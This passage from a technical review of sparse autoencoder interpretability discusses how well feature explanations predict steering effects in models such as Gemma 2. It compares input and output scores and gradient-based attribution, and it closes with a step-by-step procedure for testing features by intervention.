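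That conclusion doesn't follow, because the gain is a percentage increase over the same SAE's original score. An SAE that steered badly at first can have a large gain and still steer worse than the others. The result shows that explanation scores don't predict how much selection will help, but it doesn't show how well they predict steering with the selected features.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, compared individual features. They first projected each feature's direction onto the vocabulary, as VocabProj does, and kept the 20 highest-scoring tokens. From these they computed two scores:

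- The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among the 20.
- The output score is how much amplifying the feature raises the probability and rank of the best-placed of the 20, after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

Few features in Gemma 2 had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were common in the first half of the layers, and high output scores in the last third. The input score measures how closely the words that activate a feature match the words it would be expected to promote, and is not an explanation score. A close match did little to predict how well the feature steered.

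On AxBench, using an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, removing features with low output scores improved steering:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE steering, as AxBench first reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE steering, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE steering, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

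Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but their baseline is AxBench's published figures. In their own runs, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 in layer 20 and by 1.2 in layer 31. In a separate experiment, keeping the same number of features at random brought no significant improvement, so the output score does pick out useful features. Asking the model for the concept still worked about twice as well as using the filtered features.

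A feature can steer poorly and still affect the model's output. When the researchers strongly amplified a feature that is active on "primary", the model began to repeat "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. The explanation was right about the input, and the effect makes sense given that input, but it wouldn't help someone trying to make the model write "primary".

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses only the SAE's weights to predict the effect of steering a feature, which takes less compute than running the full intervention. How close a feature's direction is to its neighbours' partly predicts how much steering the feature needs, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value. On Qwen3-8B, one of the models tested, this closeness predicted whether a feature could be steered at all, but not how the steerable features ranked.

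Guo and colleagues use the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes:

effect ≈ change in the activations × gradient

One backward pass through the model computes the gradient for a prompt. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, an estimate based on this gradient correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the probability of the answer in 91% to 97% of the cases where removal had an effect. Predictions from a linear fit between activation and output were right in only 17% to 35%. This is worse than random guessing, probably because the fit used only the last token and often predicted no change for features that were active earlier.

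In one of their examples, Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature with the strongest statistical association with the answer hardly changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was a quarter as large as the first. They chose this example after seeing the results, but it shows how an association can single out the wrong feature.

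### When activation evidence is enough

An input-based explanation isn't meant to predict a unit's effect on the network's output. Oikarinen and colleagues define the goal of such an explanation as approximating the function from the input to the unit's activation, and they treat output-based explanations as a separate kind. By that definition, if a neuron activates on full stops, the explanation "full stops" is correct even if the neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, and a low steering score would be no reason to reject it.

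This is a good reply as long as the explanation is used only to say when the unit is active. The evidence needed depends on what someone wants to do with it:

| Use | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Finding features related to a topic | An activation test |
| Flagging texts that contain something | An activation test with precision and recall |
| Making the model write about something | Amplifying the feature |
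| Claiming that the model relies on a feature for an answer | Removing the feature or swapping its activation on those prompts |
| Removing an unwanted behaviour | Removing the feature, with a check for other changes |

It is easy to restate "this feature is active on threats" as "the model uses this feature to recognise threats", but only an intervention can support the second statement.

### A procedure for intervention tests

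An intervention test is worth adding when someone plans to change the model's behavior by altering a feature, or claims that the model uses that feature. The following steps build on the tests above.

1. **Choose the intervention that matches the claim.** Amplifying a feature far beyond its normal range shows what its direction can do. To find out what the feature contributes in ordinary use, remove it from texts in which it is active.

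2. **Narrow down the candidates.** Use an activation test to find features with the right subject, then the gradient to estimate their effects. All the features in a layer can share one backward pass per prompt, so this step costs little.

3. **Decide how many units to test.** For a general claim about a set of explanations, 100 randomly chosen features are enough to tell an accuracy of 49% from guessing on the three-way choice. Telling 49% from 56% takes about 700 features per method. For a claim about one feature, test that feature repeatedly. If each of ten rounds uses new texts and new control features, guessing gets seven or more right only 2% of the time.

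4. **Fix the strength.** Gur-Arieh and colleagues used KL divergences of 0.25 and 0.5. When they tried 1, the results were similar but more of the text was degenerate.

5. **Include several baselines.** Text written without an intervention shows what the model would have produced anyway. Other features, amplified to the same KL divergence, show whether the description fits this feature better than others. Shuffled descriptions show what the judge can score by chance. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) also uses a random direction of the same length as the feature's edit. Its judge reads the normal, steered and random-direction texts in shuffled order, without knowing which is which, and flags broken output separately. Matching the length alone isn't enough to make two interventions equally strong, as the Turkish example shows.

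6. **Use varied prompts.** *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that a feature can play a consistent role without promoting the same tokens in every context. An average over prompts could hide such an effect, so it helps to report the results for each type of prompt.

If removing a feature changes nothing, researchers can repeat the test by removing all the features with similar explanations together. An effect that appears only for the group suggests that the model spreads the concept over several features. If removing the group has no effect either, the explanation may still be right about when the feature is active, but there is no evidence that the model uses the feature on those prompts.
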